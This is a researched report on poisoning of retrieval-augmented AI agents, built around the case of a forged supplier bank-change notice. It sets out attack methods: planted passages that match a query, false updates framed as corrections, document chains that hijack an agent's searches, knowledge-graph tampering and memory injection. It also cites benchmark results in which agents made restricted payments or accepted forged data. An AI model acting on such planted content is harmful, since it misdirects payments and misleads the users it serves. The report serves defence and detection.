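# Detecting poisoned retrievals before an AI agent acts on them

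## What is a poisoned retrieval, and at what points could it be caught?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. Companies use it to let a model work with material that its training never covered, such as contracts, internal policies or last week's correspondence. Anyone who can place a document where the system searches may be able to change the answer without touching the model. A poisoned document is one that somebody has placed or altered to steer the system, and a poisoned retrieval is a set of fetched documents that contains at least one of them. The term does not cover unintentional problems such as outdated price lists or typing errors, though these can do just as much damage.

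### How a RAG system answers a question

The work starts before anyone asks anything. The operator gathers documents into a corpus, the collection from which the system will retrieve, and splits them into chunks of a paragraph or so. A small model, the encoder, turns each chunk into an embedding: a list of numbers, arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question arrives, the encoder embeds it in the same way, and the retriever ranks the chunks by how close their embeddings lie to that of the question. It passes the k closest, the top-k, to the language model, which reads them along with the question and writes an answer. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, put this into two formulas:

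R(q, D) = Top-k of σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)), for i = 1 to N

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here q is the question, D the corpus of N documents, E the encoder, and σ a measure of similarity such as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. F is the language model, P its standing instructions and y the answer. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) gives a sense of scale. One of the test corpora it uses to audit poisoning detectors holds 33,530 chunks of legal contracts. Each chunk is 150 words, its embedding has 384 numbers, and the retriever returns ten chunks per question.

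The similarity score σ measures how closely a text's subject matches the query, and no part of the first formula measures whether the text is true. A forged letter about a supplier's bank details closely matches a query about where to pay that supplier, so it would get a high similarity score.

### How an agent acts on what it retrieves

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (for instance by calling a function the model has selected) and feeds the result into the next prompt. Some function calls only look something up. Others are actions, which change something outside the conversation, such as making a payment, sending a message or running a command on a server.

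Suppose a company has an agent that can search a corpus of contracts, invoices and supplier correspondence, and pay suppliers by bank transfer. A $48,000 invoice from Harrow Paper, a supplier of many years, falls due, and the agent searches for Harrow's payment details. The search returns the original contract, two old remittance letters, and a notice on Harrow's letterhead announcing a change of bank and a new account number. A fraudster sent the notice to a shared mailbox, which the company indexes into the corpus every night. The notice is the newest of the four documents, and a change of bank would explain why the others show a different account, so the agent drafts a transfer to the new one.

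In the notation of Tran and colleagues, each turn of such an agent has four parts. First, the agent decides whether to stop or continue. If it continues, it retrieves documents, stored memories or candidate tools. The model then combines these with the result of the last tool call and produces an updated working state, an action and possibly a note to keep. Finally, the agent adds any note to its long-term memory, where later turns can retrieve it. So the forged account number can pass from the notice into the agent's plan, then into a payment, and then into a memory that remains after the notice is gone.

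This fraud is much older than AI agents. Nacha (2019), which sets the rules for US bank-to-bank payments, calls it vendor impersonation fraud, in which someone posing as a genuine contractor sends an unsolicited request to update that contractor's payment information. It belongs to a wider group of payment frauds that use forged or hijacked email, known as business email compromise. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts 2025 losses from these frauds at $3 billion. Test suites for agents now include scenarios much like the Harrow case. In one task from *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), an agent has to flag fraudulent invoices, and a planted note about a supplier's "bank migration" gives it a reason to dismiss real account mismatches.

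### Poisoned documents, hidden instructions and poisoned training data

The Harrow notice makes a false statement of fact and gives the agent no orders. The attack works if the agent does its job properly with that fact. Indirect prompt injection achieves the same result by hiding instructions in retrieved text. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, describes a legitimate-looking invoice with a concealed instruction to replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's. A defender might catch that instruction by searching for text that addresses or commands the model. The same search would probably find nothing in the Harrow notice, which reads like any other business letter. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), which tests AI security agents against false technical write-ups, makes the same distinction: its attack corrupts the retrieved evidence but not the prompt.

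Usage varies. NIST files the poisoning of a knowledge base under indirect prompt injection, and lists PoisonedRAG, the best-known attack with planted false passages, as an instance. Its grouping follows what the attacker controls, namely documents that the system will read at run time. Tran and colleagues separate the two by mechanism, misleading evidence against embedded instructions, and that is the more useful split for anyone building a detector, because the two leave different traces. (One document can of course contain both.)

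Poisoned training data is less closely related to poisoned retrieval. The attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from, which changes the model's parameters. Tran and colleagues describe backdoors of this type in both halves of a RAG system. The retriever is trained to fetch the attacker's text whenever a trigger phrase appears, and the generator is trained to misbehave when it reads one. Deleting a poisoned document from the corpus fixes the Harrow problem but doesn't repair a backdoored model.

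### Where a check can run

Kumar and Sahaym sort defences by when they act: offline, at retrieval, before generation, during generation or after it. Tran and colleagues sort them into retrieval, reranking, generation and traceback, which means searching for the responsible document after harm is discovered. Both schemes come from systems that answer questions. For an agent, it makes sense to add the tool call as a separate point, which gives five places to stop the Harrow payment.

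The earliest point at which the notice could be caught is when it enters the corpus. A check here can use the document, the rest of the collection, and, if anyone keeps it, provenance (a verifiable record of who wrote the document and how it arrived). No user is waiting, so the check can be slow. But it has to be made without knowing which question the notice will later answer, and a false alarm makes a genuine notice unavailable for every later question. Some systems have no such entry point. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies agents that search the live web, where the "corpus" includes Reddit threads that anyone can add to and whose moderation the agent's operator does not control.

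A check that runs after retrieval can compare the top-k documents with the question and with each other. It can detect that three documents give one account number and the fourth gives another, or that one chunk matches the question suspiciously well. It can't yet show how the documents will affect the model's output. It also has to run on every query, and the computation this takes varies widely by method. On a desktop processor, Kumar and Sahaym timed a clustering filter at 19 milliseconds per query and a filter that looks for contradictions between documents at more than seven seconds. Zhang and colleagues estimate that asking a language model to judge every retrieved web page would add 33 to 61% to the number of model calls their three test agents make, while judging only the user-written pages would add 7 to 11%.

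A third opportunity comes after the model has read the context and before it produces its first word. By then the model has computed internal values for every word of the notice, and a detector can inspect them for signs that the model is handling this input unusually or relying heavily on one document. Tran and colleagues list several methods that do this. This checkpoint gives the most direct view of the document's effect on the model, but a company that rents its model through a programming interface usually cannot see those values.

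The next point is the draft, which is either an answer or a plan such as "pay $48,000 to the new account". A check can now compare the agent's conclusion with the sources. A groundedness check, which tests whether the retrieved text supports the answer, will pass the Harrow plan because the notice does support it. (The same check is a reasonable guard against hallucination, a false statement that the model produces itself and that the documents do not support.) A poisoned draft also does not have to look odd. Zhang and colleagues compared poisoned reports with clean reports that the same agent wrote for the same question, and found an average similarity of 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the agent. Clean reports on different questions within one topic scored 0.72 to 0.80. That baseline is easy to beat, since different questions naturally produce different reports, but a real defender has no clean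 report on the same question to compare with.

A check at the tool call can examine the exact arguments, including the amount and the destination account. It can compare them with records outside the corpus, such as the supplier register or past payments, and it can apply a fixed rule. *A2AS* suggests requiring human confirmation for sensitive values like bank accounts. That rule would stop the Harrow transfer however persuasive the notice was, but it would also delay every genuine change of bank until someone had reviewed it.

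Leaving this last check to the agent's own judgement is riskier. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, Zhao and Lin (2026) put agents into simulated companies and switched off selected enforcement checks, so that a forbidden action would go through if the agent attempted it. In one task, the agent is asked to approve a payment of 86,400, but a retrievable policy notice lowers the limit from 100,000 to 50,000. In a controlled follow-up with six models, agents carried out the restricted action in 3.5% of runs when the records showed that they had no permission, and in 10.3% when the researchers had removed the deciding evidence. Without four privacy tasks, that gap shrinks to under two percentage points, so it should not be read as a finding about payments. Neither condition included forged evidence. A forged notice is arguably a harder test than a missing one, because it gives the agent an apparent reason to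 go ahead.

The later a poisoned retrieval is caught, the more there is to undo. If the system catches it right after retrieval, it drops one document. If it catches it after drafting a plan, it discards the plan and starts again. Once the money has been sent, recovery depends on banks. IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* reports 3,574 incidents of fraudulent domestic transfers in 2025, with losses of about $833 million, of which $507 million, or 61%, was frozen. That percentage probably overstates the typical recovery, since the process covers only incidents that victims reported and that met its criteria, and frozen money has not yet been returned to its owner.

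Late detection is a bigger problem when the agent has memory. In a test from *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026), an agent reads a forged payee on a product page and writes it into its memory file. In a second session, the user asks for another small order, and the agent relies on its note to send the payment to the forged payee, without reopening the product page. A filter on retrieved web pages would have nothing to inspect in the second session. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that weeks can pass between the poisoning of an agent's memory and the resulting action.

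### What "detect" can mean

A detector might establish that a document is false, that it is malicious, or that it is influencing the model. Researchers use the verb "detect" for all three, but one can easily be true without the others.

Whether the Harrow notice is false depends on who owns the account, which reading alone can't establish. Someone has to check with the bank or call Harrow on a number they already had. A test for falsehood would also flag a genuine notice in which Harrow's clerk had mistyped a digit, and it would pass a competitor's planted document full of true but one-sided facts.

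Whether a document is malicious depends on who wrote it and why, so the natural evidence is its provenance. But provenance can also mislead. If the fraudster sends the notice from Harrow's own hijacked mailbox, the record of origin looks correct even though the content is false. Kumar and Sahaym say this case, a fluent falsehood with legitimate provenance, is outside the scope of the detectors they audit.

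Influence depends on how the model responds to a document. The notice had influence if the agent would have chosen a different account without it, and one can test this by removing the notice and running the query again. Tran and colleagues describe filters that look for passages with a disproportionate effect on the answer. But a genuine change of bank should also have a large effect, and a poisoned document that the model ignores does no harm on that occasion.

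An agent about to make a payment needs to know whether the account is wrong and whether the payment depends on that account, but it doesn't need to know anyone's motives. The company's security staff do, because a forger who planted one notice may have planted others.

### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each document a suspicion score and flag those that score above a chosen threshold. Say a detector scores ten retrieved documents from 0 to 1. Two are poisoned, with scores of 0.90 and 0.60. Eight are clean, with scores of 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The choice of threshold affects both the miss rate, which is the share of poisoned documents the detector lets through, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of clean documents it flags.

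| Flag at or above | Poisoned flagged | Clean flagged | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 8 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 0.80 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 8 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 8 | 100% | 0% |

Each row is an operating point, meaning a threshold and the two error rates that follow from it. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how the detector ranks the documents, not on the threshold. It is the probability that a random poisoned document scores above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of one poisoned and one clean document, and the poisoned document scores higher in all but one, where it scores 0.60 and the clean one scores 0.70. The AUROC is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94, in every row, including the bottom one, where the detector catches nothing.

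The rarity of poisoned documents also matters. With one poisoned document among 8,000 clean ones, the threshold of 0.50 would produce about a thousand false alarms for a single true one. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports how many attacks a detector catches at fixed false-positive rates of 1, 5 and 10%, because harmless inputs dominate real traffic and even modest rates can make a safeguard unusable. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which also tests detectors of prompt injection, the best detector scores 0.9985 on a ranking measure related to AUROC. Yet on a set of deliberately difficult harmless inputs, the researchers could not get its false-positive rate below 15.5% while still catching at least half of the attacks, even when they used the correct labels to choose the threshold.

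## How does a poisoned document change what an agent decides and does?

The Harrow notice can redirect a payment only if the agent's search for Harrow's bank details returns the notice and the model then takes the account number from it instead of from the older documents. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. They built their attack to meet both, and much of the later work uses that attack as a baseline.

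### The two conditions

In their set-up, the attacker chooses a question and a false answer to it, and can add a few texts to the corpus. The attacker cannot read the rest of the corpus or query the language model, and in the harder version of the test also knows nothing about the retriever. To meet the generation condition, Zou and colleagues aim for a text that makes the model give the false answer when it reads only that text. They reason that such a text will also make the false answer more likely when the model reads it alongside others.

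PoisonedRAG tested an attack on 100 questions for each of three corpora, which held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. The attacker planted five texts for each question, and the retriever passed five texts to the model. Without an attack, the system answered 70 to 83% of the questions correctly. When the model was Google's PaLM 2 and the attacker did not know the retriever, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions on the three corpora. With GPT-4, the rates were 97%, 93% and 92%.

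Zou and colleagues also ran attacks that aim at only one of the conditions. These are the results on Natural Questions, a corpus drawn from Wikipedia:

| What the planted text does | Planted share of the top five | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the question but argues for nothing | 100% | 3% |
| States the falsehood, with no extra effort to match the question | 48% | 69% |
| Does both (PoisonedRAG) | 96% | 97% |

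The retriever always returned text that only matched the question, but that text almost never changed the answer. Plain false passages filled about half of the top five results, which was enough to succeed on 69% of questions. On HotpotQA, another of the three corpora, they succeeded on every question. So an attacker may not need any special technique to get past the retriever. Writing about the right subject can be enough, as it probably would be for a letter about Harrow's bank account.

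However, the 97% comes from a test in which the model had almost no genuine evidence to weigh against the planted texts. The attacker planted five texts, and on average they filled 4.8 of the five retrieval places. The Harrow agent reads one forged document alongside three genuine ones, which makes the attack harder.

### One document, framed as an update

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) address that harder case in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They argue that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the texts that imply the correct answer, and that getting so many texts into a corpus takes a lot of effort and raises the risk of discovery. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants a single text per question. In tests on three sets of questions, it had higher success rates than four earlier attacks.

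The planted text dismisses the correct answer as outdated, then presents the false answer as the latest information. The attacker must therefore know the correct answer, which is rarely difficult because anyone who can use the system can ask it beforehand. A second version rewrites the claim as connected prose to sway the answers to related questions too, including ones the attacker never thought of.

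Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to language models' tendency to trust recent information. This tendency is sensible, because when two documents disagree about a price or a phone number, the newer one is usually right. A bare falsehood leaves the model with a contradiction to resolve, but a false correction also supplies the resolution. The Harrow notice, for example, announces a change of bank, so the older documents no longer count as evidence against it.

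### Agents that search more than once

The systems in these tests search once and then answer. An agent can keep searching, and Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *KidnapRAG* that this protects it against a single bad document. The agent compares each result with what it is trying to find out, discards what does not fit and searches again. In one of their examples, the question is whether Broughtonia and Laeliocattleya are both orchids. A poisoned document says the obvious answer is wrong and gives another. The agent notes that the information conflicts, returns to the question and looks up the second plant.

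Choi and colleagues adapted the PoisonedRAG method to agents' own searches and tested it on two agent designs, four open-weight models and three sets of questions that require facts from several documents. The attack produced the attacker's answer in 0 to 10% of cases. Better search may not fully explain this low rate. The attacker's answer was a harmful statement, which the researchers withhold, so some of the resistance could come from the models' safety training.

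Their own attack targets the agent's searches, using several planted documents in sequence. The first appears in the results of one of the agent's own queries, claims that the question rests on a mistake and recommends a different search. That search is for something so obscure that only the attacker's documents mention it, so the agent then reads little else. Further documents keep it on this path, and the last one supplies the attacker's answer. By then the agent has read several sources that support one another, and its reasoning has moved far from the user's question.

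The attack succeeded in 23 to 78% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. It also reduced correct answers. With QwQ-32B, the share of HotpotQA questions answered correctly fell from 71% to 35%. The sequence seems to matter more than the content. When Choi and colleagues merged the same material into one document, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 51% to 6% for QwQ-32B and from 39% to 12% for Qwen2.5-32B.

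The attacker needs to publish pages that the agent's search engine will index. Seeing the agent's intermediate searches, which some commercial services display to their users, also helps. Without access to those searches, the attack's success rate against QwQ-32B on HotpotQA was 38% instead of 51%.

The result is limited evidence about the effect of false statements, because the last document in the chain orders the model to output a particular sentence, which makes it an indirect prompt injection. When the researchers removed that document, the attack's success rate fell to zero, but they did not replace it with one that merely asserts the false answer. Some older injection attacks also did fairly well against the weaker set-ups, reaching 46% in one case. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025.

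Still, the idea applies to the Harrow case. A cautious agent might check the notice by searching for confirmation that Harrow has changed banks. If the fraudster has anticipated that search and planted forged confirmation, the agent will find it, and the payment will look safer than it did before the search.

### Recommendations from pages that anyone can edit

The deep-research study by Zhang and colleagues (not the Zhang behind CorruptRAG) seems at first to contradict the finding that a single bad document has little effect on searching agents. It gave three open-source research agents 176 questions in 11 topic groups, on matters like cancelling a subscription, choosing antivirus software or finding a good restaurant. Between 17 and 23% of the web addresses the agents retrieved led to user-generated content, and the same pages kept coming up. One agent retrieved the same YouTube page for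 11 product-comparison questions. An attacker can therefore reach a whole topic by commenting on one popular page, without guessing anyone's question or the searches that follow from it.

The researchers intercepted the agents' search results and added text to them, rather than posting anything on the live web. They did this only when the search had returned the targeted page on its own. In the main test, they added about 13 words recommending a fictional product or business to the short preview of one page in the results.

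| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports that name the fictional product or business | The same, among runs that retrieved the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

The fictional name appeared in a report only when the agent had retrieved the altered page, so the attack could succeed no more often than the page was retrieved. In a second test, the agents received full Reddit threads, with a longer passage added at the very end of up to three of them. The planted text made up less than 4% of everything the agents retrieved, but the fictional name still appeared in 30 to 53% of the reports from runs that retrieved that text.

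The results probably differ from KidnapRAG's because the questions are of a different type. Whether two plants are both orchids has a correct answer, which a few more searches will find. But no web page contradicts the claim that a restaurant called Sol Azteca serves good Mexican food near Austin, because the restaurant does not exist. The report can also include it without dropping any genuine recommendations. A company's purchasing agent would face both types of question. When asked where to pay Harrow, it has old records that contradict a forgery, but when asked to find a new paper supplier, it may have no evidence against a planted recommendation.

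Plausibility also mattered. When the altered page came up, a fictional roadside-assistance service appeared in 45 to 100% of the reports, depending on the agent, and a fictional cryptocurrency appeared in 0 to 30%. These per-topic figures come from small numbers of runs. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more sceptical of an unknown currency.

All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers couldn't run the attack on commercial services without publishing false content. They did count the sources cited by two of those services, and found that user-generated pages made up 12% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% in those of OpenAI's equivalent. Citations show only part of what an agent has read, but the gap suggests that some products are considerably more exposed than others.

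### False data from a trusted tool

Agents also retrieve facts from structured databases, which don't rank results by similarity. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) studied a knowledge graph, a database that stores things as nodes and the relations between them as links. This production graph has about 42 million nodes describing a large body of software, and AI agents query it to answer questions about the code.

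In the main scenario, the researchers added three nodes to the graph, including one for a nonexistent function that supposedly cleans user input before it reaches a database. They then asked an agent whether the software was protected against SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through an input field. Before the change, the agent had found no record of any protection and said that it could not confirm any. Afterwards, it traced the path through the graph to the invented function and, reasoning correctly from the data it had, concluded that the risk appeared to be under control.

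The researchers repeated this 30 times with each of nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. One trial timed out, and the model accepted the false claim in the other 269. Six of those acceptances were answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that added caveats; if they are not counted as acceptances, that model's rate is 80%. The tool returned prepared data in these trials, but a rerun against a live poisoned database gave nearly the same results.

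The wording of the question had a large effect. In the 269 trials, the researchers asked for a yes or no. When they instead asked three of the models for a general analysis of the code's security, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the models tended to hedge. An agent making a payment has less room to hedge because it has to enter one account number, so the results for direct questions are probably the better guide to the Harrow case.

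The quality of the forgery also mattered. The three models always rejected crude entries with suspicious names, accepted passable ones in 15 to 32% of trials, and always accepted entries that followed the database's own naming conventions. In another scenario, the planted data recommended obviously insecure code, and the models followed it in only 0 to 20% of trials. It looks as if they were judging whether the content was plausible and had no way to judge where it came from.

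GPT-5.1 always accepted the false data when it arrived as the result of a tool call, but never when the researchers pasted it into the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o accepted it almost every time in both forms, so the difference does not hold for every model. But a company that tests its agent by pasting forged documents into a chat window could overestimate how well the agent resists them.

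One variant resembles the update framing in CorruptRAG. The researchers changed the security details on an existing record without adding any nodes, then showed three models both the original and the altered record. The models still accepted the altered version in 97 to 100% of trials, as they would a routine update.

The attack requires permission to write to the database. In the system that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues studied, any logged-in user had it, because the agents' tools shared one set of credentials. An outsider would have to trick an employee or compromise the software that fills the graph. The agents in the main test also had only one source to consult, so the near-perfect acceptance rate shows what happens when an agent cannot cross-check, which is a different matter from what happens when it can and doesn't. (*Poisoned Playbooks* tests a similar weakness in security agents.)

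### Poison in long-term memory

*After the Attacker Leaves* used the forged payee to show how an agent's memory can carry poison from one session into the next. *AgentPoison*, from 2024, describes itself as the first backdoor attack planted in an agent's memory or knowledge base. Researchers have since studied how little access an attacker needs, whether poison survives in real memory systems, and how long it can go unnoticed.

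*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* reduced the access an attacker needs to that of an ordinary user. In its attack, MINJA, the attacker sends queries to the agent. The agent stores records of these exchanges, which contain faulty reasoning, and later retrieves them as examples of how to handle a different request. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports success rates of over 95% for getting the records into memory and over 70% for the attack as a whole. It also cites a January 2026 caveat that such figures come from idealised conditions.

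According to *MemPoison* (2026), earlier attacks relied on simplifying assumptions about memory, whereas many real systems extract what seems worth keeping and discard the rest. Its own attack is designed to survive that selection. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found large differences between several memory systems tested with a current model, GPT-5.6-Luna. On its two measures of how far poison reaches later tasks, the highest figures were 45.7% and 21.0%, using planted text that nobody had optimised. One system, Mem0, took in the planted information in only 61% of attempts. The researchers think this may be because Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session, and the poison can get lost in the summary.

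*MemoryDojo* also reports that traces of the poison turned up in memories other than the ones that first contained it, so deleting the original entry may not remove all of the poison. If the Harrow agent has saved the forged account number and later writes a summary of its supplier payments, the number could end up in both the saved entry and the summary.

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina studied timing in 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. Their paper appeared in the journal *IEEE Access*, according to *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. One of the two researchers also describes the work for general readers in Stuff. The four types of attack were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The researchers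 tracked the agent's behaviour from step to step, not only whether the attack succeeded.

In some attacks, the agent's behaviour was hard to tell from normal for most of the interaction. Slow drift and backdoor triggering in particular could get past evaluations that looked at one step at a time, and became apparent only in later interactions. Before an attack took effect, the agent's behaviour could look more suspicious at one stage and less so at the next. A security team therefore learns little from seeing an agent behave normally right after it reads something dubious. The researchers constructed the attacks themselves, so the study does not estimate how common such attacks are.

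Checking each entry when the agent saves it also has limits. Gao and colleagues (2026), in an unrelated paper also called *MemPoison*, show that such checks miss records that look harmless but become harmful later, either when the agent retrieves them together or when a particular trigger appears. *DriftGuard* (2026), which reviews recent attacks of this kind, mentions one that plants several fragments, each harmless alone. For example, one saved note might say that Harrow has a new finance contact, and another that this contact confirms account changes by email. Together, they could make a forged notice look verified.

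The false memory can also be about the user. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a document, web page or code repository leads an assistant to store something untrue about its user. The memory can go unused for a while and then come up in several later conversations, where the assistant treats the attacker's claim as background knowledge about the user.

Agents that handle money are an obvious target. Princeton researchers tested false memories in such agents. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, d'Oleire Uquillas illustrates the result with an assistant that goes on a spending spree because it misremembers an old message on the chat platform Discord.

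### Demonstrations on real products and attempts in the wild

Some of these attacks have worked on commercial products. In Help Net Security's interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco discusses MemoryTrap, a method of compromising the memory of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. One poisoned memory, he explains, could spread to other sessions, other users and subagents, the helpers an agent delegates work to. Cisco disclosed the method, and the weakness no longer exists. iXBT's article describes a demonstration by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, on an agent built with Amazon's Bedrock service. Hidden instructions altered the agent's summary of a session, and the summary carried those instructions into later sessions.

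Forcepoint, another security company, built a proof of concept that is closer to the Harrow case. In it, according to IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?*, a travel assistant reads a web page with hidden text, stores a fake booking provider as a useful fact, and recommends it when the user later asks for travel advice. Forcepoint says an attacker might also plant fake vendors or fake approval chains. These are all researchers' demonstrations, not real attacks.

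The best evidence of real attempts comes from Microsoft (2026). Over 60 days, its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written to plant a memory in the assistant. When a user clicked a button labelled "Summarize with AI", the assistant gave a summary but also received an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were all legitimate businesses seeking publicity, and they included a security vendor. Free software for making such buttons is available online.

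These instructions were in a link, unlike poisoned documents in a corpus. Microsoft also counted attempts, and how well they worked varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, Microsoft could not reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Still, the finding shows that ordinary companies will try to influence what an assistant remembers when the tools are free and the gain is commercial.

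After Zhang and colleagues circulated a draft of their deep-research study, moderators of Reddit communities on medical supplements said that people were already trying to plant such text there, and changed their moderation practices. The researchers then simulated the threat with 460 questions adapted from supplement forums. Their research agent recommended a non-existent compound in 10% of the reports. The altered pages came up for only about a fifth of the questions, but the agent recommended the compound in nearly half of those cases.

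None of these accounts includes a confirmed loss. In IT Pro's November 2026 article *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT security firm Conscia, says attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely. He thinks mainly researchers are demonstrating it, and that this gives companies time to prepare.

That fits the public evidence, though successful attacks on payments might be hard to recognise. If the Harrow agent sent $48,000 to a forged account, the company would see what looked like ordinary vendor impersonation and report it as that. To find out that the agent had relied on a retrieved notice, someone would have to reconstruct what it read, and if its memory was poisoned, it might have read the notice weeks earlier. The people who compile fraud statistics have no reason to separate such a case from one in which a human clerk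 believed the letter.

The attack also requires little extra work from people who already commit this fraud. Until recently, a forged bank-change notice had to convince a member of staff. An agent that can make payments may consider the same notice when deciding where to send money, without any person having read it.

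## Can a poisoned answer be told from an ordinary hallucination?

Suppose an employee notices that the Harrow agent has drafted a payment to an account that isn't Harrow's. The account number could have come from the forged notice, or the model could have miscopied a genuine one. A miscopied number is a hallucination, and running the agent again will probably correct it. If the number came from the forged notice, a second run will probably produce the same draft, and the company needs to remove the notice, check the agent's memory and look for other forgeries. Researchers have built many hallucination detectors, which would be useful here if they also caught poisoned answers.

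### Support and truth

Whether the retrieved text supports the answer and whether that text is true are separate questions. Together they give four cases:

| | The text is true | The text is false |
|---|---|---|
| The text supports the answer | Correct answer. The agent uses the account in Harrow's contract. | Successful poisoning. The agent uses the account in the forged notice. |
| The text does not support the answer | Hallucination. The agent swaps two digits of the account in the contract. | The attacker's answer has not got through. The agent may still hallucinate, or may answer correctly from parametric knowledge. |

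"The text" here means the passage the answer seems to draw on, because one search can return both true and false documents, as the Harrow search does. The top-right cell also includes answers copied from documents that were written in good faith but are outdated or wrong.

A groundedness check tests only the difference between the two rows. *WinSyn* (2026), a system for testing question answering on company documents, includes a typical set of instructions for such a check. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, searches the retrieved chunks for evidence for each, and marks the claim as supported, partially supported or unsupported. The score is:

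score = (supported claims + ½ × partially supported claims) / all claims

Suppose the Harrow agent's draft makes two claims, that Harrow has changed banks and that its new account is the one in the notice. The notice supports both, so the check scores the draft 2/2, or 1, even though the account is the fraudster's. If the model had swapped two digits while copying the account number, the second claim would be unsupported and the score would fall to 0.5.

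The contract and the two old remittance letters do not lower the score either, because under these instructions a claim counts as unsupported only if no retrieved chunk supports it, and one forged notice is enough. The check is working as designed, since the instructions define the property as "grounding in retrieved evidence, not factual correctness against the reference."

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work mostly used "hallucination" to mean text that was unfaithful to a given source, while later definitions also cover false statements about the world. Under the broader definition, a successfully poisoned answer is also a hallucination. A detector may then get credit for catching poisoned answers in a test where the researchers had an answer key, but the Harrow agent has none when it drafts a payment.

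### What hallucination detectors assume

Other detectors examine how the model arrived at its answer. The simplest use the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) as it wrote. A common summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ)), for t = 1 to T

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p(yₜ) is the probability of token yₜ given the question, the documents and the answer so far. The perplexity would be about 1.1 if every token had a probability of 0.9, and 2 if every token had a probability of 0.5. A detector flags answers with high perplexity, on the assumption that the model gives lower probabilities to claims that the documents do not support.

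That assumption sometimes holds. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, tested it on four small open-weight models and two question sets. They had each model write faithful answers and answers with one unsupported change, such as a wrong name, date or number. They matched the two groups by length so that a detector could not succeed by picking out the longer answers. Perplexity separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91.

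The result changed when the model received only the top-ranked passage and made its errors without prompting. In two combinations of model and question set, the AUROC fell to 0.29 and 0.20, well below chance, so unsupported answers usually looked more certain than supported ones. When the passage lacked the decisive fact, the model often filled the gap fluently from parametric knowledge. Adding a second passage brought both figures back to about 0.75. The 0.20 figure rests on only seven supported answers out of 100, though even the top of its confidence interval is below chance.

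Performance was also modest on answers the researchers had not constructed. On 875 answers human annotators had checked, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.58.

Uncertainty scores can also raise false alarms about good answers. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) found in *INTRYGUE* that correct answers based on the retrieved text can still have high entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The parts of the model that copy text from the context reduce entropy, but they also seem to activate other neurons that raise it.

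Other detectors put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness, and measure how well the answers agree. A well-known version, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning, so that two wordings of the same fact count as agreement. The assumption is that a model without the right information will guess, and that its guesses will vary.

However, some hallucinations are stable and confident. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested models on factual questions without retrieved documents. They looked for questions that a model could answer correctly when asked plainly but answered wrongly, with high certainty, under a different prompt. They reported a frequency of 9 to 43% for such errors.

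Kim and colleagues found a related weakness when they re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucination. The detection methods gave higher hallucination scores to answers that expressed uncertainty than to confident errors. An answer that begins "I'm not sure, but" already warns its reader, so a detector is most useful on answers without such a warning. They also surveyed 24 researchers who had written papers on hallucination. All but one said hallucination and uncertainty should be kept separate, but only four said their own paper had done so.

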